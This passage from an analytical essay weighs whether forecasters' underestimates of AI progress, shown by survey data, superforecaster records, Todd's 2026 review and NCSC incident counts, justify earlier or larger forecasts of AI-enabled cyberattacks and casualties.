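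Neither survey is a careful forecast, because the respondents were volunteers or invited executives who didn't have to give exact probabilities and lost nothing by being wrong. Many also worked in security, where underestimating a threat is more embarrassing than exaggerating it. Both surveys covered attacks in general, so they reveal little about what respondents would have expected from AI agents.

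The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, ran a more careful exercise in 2022. It asked experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) how likely AI was to cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The typical AI expert said 12% and the typical superforecaster about 2%. These estimates cover every way AI might kill people, including pandemics and loss of control, not just cyberattacks. SaferAI's panel considered AI-enabled cyberattacks specifically, but it estimated losses in dollars.

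The institute later checked the participants' short-term forecasts. On average, superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Participants with more accurate short-term forecasts were about as worried about catastrophe as the others, which suggests that predicting AI's progress and predicting its harm are fairly separate skills.

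### Does the error carry over from capabilities to harm?

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published in October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that nearly everyone had again expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most and AI experts less so, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd expects faster progress than most people do, but he had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

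This is a reason to forecast earlier dates for cyber capabilities. An analyst who relied on superforecasters in 2025 would probably have expected something like the Zero Energy result to come years later than it did. It also makes predictions by company leaders such as Amodei about what models will soon be able to do a little more credible, although his 6 to 12 months could be slightly too optimistic.

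It is less clear what the error implies for harm. A simple way to separate the two is:

chance of harm = chance of the capability × chance of harm given the capability

Suppose a forecaster in 2025 thought there was a 30% chance that AI agents would be able to take over well-defended networks by 2027, and a 10% chance that agents with this ability would cause a country-wide attack. Ignoring other routes to the same harm, the forecaster's probability of such an attack is 3%. If agents gain the ability early, that probability should rise to 10%. Having underestimated AI progress is no reason to go above 10% unless the forecaster also underestimated the chance that agents with this ability would cause an attack.

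The second number depends on attackers' motives, the state of defences and how quickly services recover. Forecasters' underestimates of progress in mathematics don't show that they also underestimate those things, and the forecasts in the Pew and World Economic Forum surveys were too pessimistic. But the respondents, in 2014 and 2023, were thinking about human hackers. If their forecasts were wrong because hackers lacked the skill or the time, agents could remove that obstacle.

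One of Todd's findings suggests that the error extends beyond test scores. Superforecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it had passed $100 billion by July. Revenue depends on how quickly people adopt AI, so forecasters underestimated at least one of its real-world effects. Criminals can also adopt useful tools quickly, as the spread of ARTEX within weeks of its release suggests. But states may be slower to use AI to attack a rival's grid, because they would risk a war, whereas companies that buy AI usually benefit straight away.

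The events of 2026 suggest that harm from new AI capabilities arrives after a delay. In June, the Five Eyes warned of a transformation within months. Martin reported that by late September software companies had been issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC announced that a marked rise in attacks had begun in September. The June warning was therefore roughly right about timing.

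The delay may exist partly because attackers prefer cheap models that nobody can switch off. If so, the date that matters is when open-weight models reach a given level, not when OpenAI's or Anthropic's models do. Under the NCSC's forecast, Zero Energy-level ability would spread in 2027. That would give defenders some time, though Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the agency, argues that they can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

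Serious harm hasn't kept pace with AI capability so far. The NCSC rated 80 incidents as nationally significant in the year to August 2026, down from 204 the year before, even though models had become far better at hacking. The fall doesn't show that AI made Britain safer, because the NCSC may have changed how it classifies incidents and the year ended just before the autumn wave. But the number should have risen if better models automatically led to more serious attacks.

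Past errors therefore justify revising forecasts of intrusions more than forecasts of deaths. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how soon agents would be able to break into systems, and the autumn attacks show that some of that error has already carried over into real break-ins. There is no comparable series of forecasts for mass casualties, and the closest substitutes erred in the opposite direction. Todd's findings make it reasonable to expect a country-wide attack a few years earlier, but raising the expected death toll would require separate evidence about hospitals, power grids and industrial plants.
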